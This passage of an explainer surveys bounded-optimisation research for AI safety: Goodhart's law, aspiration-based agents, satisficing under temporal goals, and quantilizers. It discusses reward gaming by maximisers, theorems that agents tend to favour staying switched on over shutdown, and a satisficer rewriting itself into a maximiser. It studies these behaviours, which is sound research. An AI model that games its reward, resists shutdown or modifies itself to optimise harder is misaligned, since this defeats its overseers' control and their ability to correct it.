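| All 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Top half | 7.5 |
| Top tenth | 9.1 |
| Top fiftieth | 7.5 |
| Top hundredth | 5.0 |

Being more selective helps at first, because most high scores belong to good routes. Eventually the ten faulty routes replace the good ones among the top scores, and choosing a top-scoring route is no better than choosing at random, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when optimisation backfires in this way. It writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and examines the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. The result depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, a higher measure still indicates a better option on average, although the correlation slowly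 weakens. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, so pushing the measure higher makes the outcome worse.

When errors have thick tails, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. That means keeping about half the options with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99. Picking from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

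*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. In the routes example, a designer would have to know how many scores were wrong to find that point. The paper's claim that severe failure is the plausible default is less secure, because it depends on what kind of errors real training objectives have, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

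### A target range instead of a maximum

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that has no reward to maximise. The designer chooses several measures of what happens during a run and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called the aspiration set. In one example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c, the set is

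$$\{(o,a,c): o,a\ge 0,\; c\le o+a=10\}$$

The set must be convex, which means that any average of acceptable totals is also acceptable. The agent needs a model of its environment, and no state may occur twice in a run. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a program works backwards from the end to estimate which expected totals are still achievable from each state and after each action.
2. In a state with target set ℰ, the agent gives each candidate action a its own target ℰₐ and a probability p(a), so that the average of these targets lies within ℰ.
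3. It draws an action and sets a target for the next state, so that the average over all possible next states lies within ℰₐ.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the run ends.

In symbols, the targets must satisfy

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\mathcal E_a\subseteq\mathcal E\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal E_{s'}\big)\subseteq\mathcal E_a$$

where f is the amount that the step itself adds to each measure.

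Suppose a robot should pick between 9 and 11 kilograms of apples on average. It drives into an orchard and arrives with equal probability at a poor tree, where it can pick 0 to 10 kilograms, or a rich one, where it can pick 10 to 20. Its average harvest can therefore be anywhere from 5 to 15 kilograms. The middle of the target, 10, is also the middle of that range, so the algorithm centres the target for each tree on the middle of that tree's range. The robot aims for 4 to 6 kilograms at the poor tree and 14 to 16 at the rich one, which gives an average of 9 to 11.

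Suppose the robot can fill a crate of 10, 12, 16 or 20 kilograms at the rich tree. If it has some other reason to prefer the 16-kilogram crate, it can always fill that one. If it prefers the 20-kilogram crate, it has to fill a smaller one some of the time to keep the average at 16. For example, it could fill the 20-kilogram crate half the time and the 12-kilogram crate the other half.

With several measures, the set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues approximate it from inside with a simplex, which is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner gives the expected totals of one reference policy. If a target doesn't fit inside the simplex for the next state, the algorithm shifts and shrinks the target until it fits.

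They prove that the agent's expected totals fall within the aspiration set whenever that set overlaps the initial simplex. If the aspiration is achievable, some choice of deterministic reference policies produces such an overlap. Preparing for a run takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. The computation at each step is linear in the number of actions and polynomial in the number of measures, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

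They don't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In simulations with random ten-step environments and d measures, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average for every d from 1 to 8. Their other demonstration is a ten-step run on a 5-by-5 grid, so the experiments don't show whether such an agent is safer than a maximiser.

The guarantee also applies only to averages. The apple robot returns with about 5 kilograms on half its runs and 15 on the rest, so it may never bring back between 9 and 11, even though it could have picked exactly 10 at either tree. The general scheme allows that choice, but the rule for passing targets down to the trees doesn't search for it.

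### Choosing among policies that meet the target

An aspiration set can include probability thresholds as well as cost budgets, because a designer can write both as limits on expected totals. A requirement to arrive with probability at least 0.9 and crash with probability at most 0.05 becomes the set [0.9, 1] × [0, 0.05].

The courier could also have a reward target, such as an average of at least 5 points with a crash probability of at most 0.05. It would then meet both requirements by taking the shortcut on between a sixth and a quarter of its runs. A maximiser always chooses a quarter, but this courier can use other criteria to choose within the range.

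Dima and colleagues suggest several such criteria. The agent could prefer actions that make its totals less variable, or stay close to a default policy learned from people. Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is the highest entropy any policy could give the sequence of future states. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, which is 0 for a state with one possible future and ln 8, or about 2.1, for a state with eight.

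They advise against minimising any of these criteria, because that would make the agent an optimiser again. Instead, the agent draws actions at random and gives those with better safety scores a higher probability.

### When there is no best strategy

The maximum reward may not exist, and *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* gives this as another reason to aim for a set level instead. The paper considers a robot that must satisfy an LTL formula whatever its environment does, and whose reward at step t is divided by dᵗ. Setting d to 1.5 means a discount factor γ of 2/3.

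In the paper's example, the robot can move freely between a state with a positive reward and one with a negative reward. The formula requires it to keep returning to the bad state forever. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1, d is 1.5, and the robot starts in the good state. Staying there would earn 3 points but violate the formula. Every strategy that satisfies the formula earns less than 3, and the robot can always gain a little by postponing its visits to the bad state, so none of them is the best. But the robot can achieve a level of 2.9, since visiting the bad state every eighth step earns 2.92.

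Earlier algorithms looked for the best strategy that satisfied the formula, but they could return a worse one. A level makes the problem easier because it turns the reward into a yes-or-no condition, which an automaton can check just as it checks an LTL formula. For a level of 0, the automaton reads the rewards one by one and updates a balance:

$$b\leftarrow d\cdot b+r$$

The balance is the total so far, scaled so that the latest reward has its full weight. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and d is 1.5, later rewards can make up a deficit of at most 2. The automaton therefore rejects a run that starts with −1, −1, because its balance is −2.5. If a run starts with −1, 0, its balance is −1.5, and it still reaches the level if it earns 1 at every later step.

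When d and the rewards are whole numbers, the balance can take only finitely many values before the answer is certain. With a fractional d, it can take ever finer values, so no finite automaton can track it exactly. The 2022 method rounds the balance down after each step, so the automaton may reject a run that barely reaches the level, but it never accepts one that falls short.

A program then combines this automaton with the one for the formula and solves the resulting game by standard methods. Any strategy it finds satisfies the formula and reaches the level on every run, so the algorithm is sound, and it was the first sound one for fractional values of d. It isn't complete, because it can miss a strategy that only just reaches the level.

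The tests involved a robot that collects groceries while keeping its distance from a person, and a robot arm that picks blocks off a conveyor belt across from a person. The program solved almost all of the 27 tasks with three values of d and a time limit of 750 seconds. A smaller d makes the robot look further ahead, and in the grocery tests this kept the person from trapping it. But the automaton's size grows with 1/(d − 1)², so lowering d from 1.5 to 1.125 makes the automaton about 16 times larger.

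This guarantee is stronger than the one for aspiration-based agents, since it covers every run and the worst behaviour of the environment. But the method has no secondary criteria, so it accepts any strategy that wins the game, however unusual.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designer supplies a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser among the actions in that distribution.

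No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost c that is never negative,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

The designer doesn't need to know the cost. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves higher expected utility while keeping to this bound for every possible cost.

An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of the 1,000 routes is a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution gives every route the same probability. Suppose one of the ten faulty routes crosses a playground and does 1,000 points of harm, which neither its score nor its listed value includes.

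| Rule | Chance of crossing the playground | Expected harm | Average value minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any route at random | 0.001 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Top half (q = 0.5) | 0.002 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Top tenth (q = 0.1) | 0.01 | 10 | −0.9 |
| Highest score, if that is the playground route | 1 | 1,000 | about −990 |

Both quantilizers do far better than this maximiser, but the 0.1-quantilizer still does more harm than good. To choose q well, the designer needs some idea of how much hidden harm the base distribution contains.

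*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the score. It holds if the score may overestimate performance but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits that offset hidden harms, a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this the appropriate assumption for fully general, autonomous tasks, so the guarantee would apply only to narrower tasks.

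Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to the finishing line, but it was rewarded for how far right it was, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and outperformed the maximisers in all three games. Compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and in a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee.

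Repeated choices weaken the bound. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as in the base distribution. To keep the factor at 2, it would have to rank whole ten-step plans and pick from the top half.

### Acceptable policies can still be extreme

If the apple robot only had to bring back at least 9 kilograms, it could strip every tree in the orchard. An upper limit of 11 kilograms prevents that, but the robot might still drive through a hedge. The less the target specifies, the more the agent's safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable policies. Simon's house seller could take the first acceptable offer because buyers made him ordinary offers, but a planning program generates its own options, and the first acceptable one may be strange.

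Dima and colleagues defend choosing at random by arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That seems right for single actions but less so for complete plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that many decision rules tend to favour staying active and keeping options open, even if they don't maximise. This holds if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. A post with the same title lists satisficers among the affected designs, along with quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans.

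The idea behind the proof is to count outcomes. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of nine others. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach its level. If we average over all the ways of assigning utilities to the ten outcomes, 90% of the time it picks one that requires staying on.

This concerns most of the utility functions an agent could have, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one carefully chosen function will do. A quantilizer based on human behaviour also doesn't start from a uniform distribution. Aspiration-based agents are harder to classify, because they draw individual actions at random but steer them towards a target. Disordering potential should help here, since it counts against states from which the agent could bring about many different futures.

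### A satisficer that becomes a maximiser

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises a different objection. An agent that maximises a utility will achieve at least as much of it as one that satisfices, so if a satisficer can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to reach its target. It could also build a separate maximiser.

A comment on the post gives an example. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is only 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to the 9 she needs.

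Sally's problem comes from applying the level of 9 again after the toss. An aspiration-based agent would instead adjust its target to 8 if it lost and 10 if it won, so it would refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting itself. It would act exactly as a maximiser does, but only because 9 is the highest expectation the game allows. With a level of 8.5, Sally would not need to change.

A good-enough requirement removes the need for a maximiser but doesn't forbid one. If the requirement sets only a lower limit, a maximiser that reaches it is still acceptable. An upper limit below the maximum excludes any policy that maximises the same measure from start to finish, but the agent could still use a maximiser for part of the task, or one that maximises a different measure.

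MIRI also replies that a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If people rarely hand decisions over to a maximiser, the base distribution gives that action a low probability, and a quantilizer can raise it by a factor of at most 1/q. But people use optimisation software all the time, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that much practical optimisation works by finding something that can itself search for a solution. The designer would have to ensure that the base distribution distinguishes ordinary software from a dangerous maximiser.

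### Levels set too high

With a crash limit of 0.05, a level of 5 points leaves the courier a choice of policies. A level of 5.5 leaves only the policy that a maximiser would choose. At a level of 6, no policy qualifies, so the agent needs a further rule, as the merchant did when every action broke a norm.

A flawed measure makes this worse, because a level may look achievable even when no good option can reach it. Good routes score at most 10 points, so a designer who requires 11 gets one of the ten faulty routes every time.

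A comment on *When to use quantilization* describes a similar effect among teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If pay depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers have less reason to do so because they can expect to reach it by teaching well, but weaker teachers still teach to the test to improve their chances.

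Low levels also reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure because it restricts the agent's planning and execution across the board, which is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. The report is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, so that the agent can perform well over short periods without learning elaborate schemes that bring rewards later.

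How much performance an agent loses by stopping at good enough depends on the task. If a customer needs ten pieces of fruit, an eleventh is worth little, so the agent loses almost nothing by stopping at ten. But a better result may be worth a great deal when the task is to find a cure for a disease, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep raising the level that counts as good enough.
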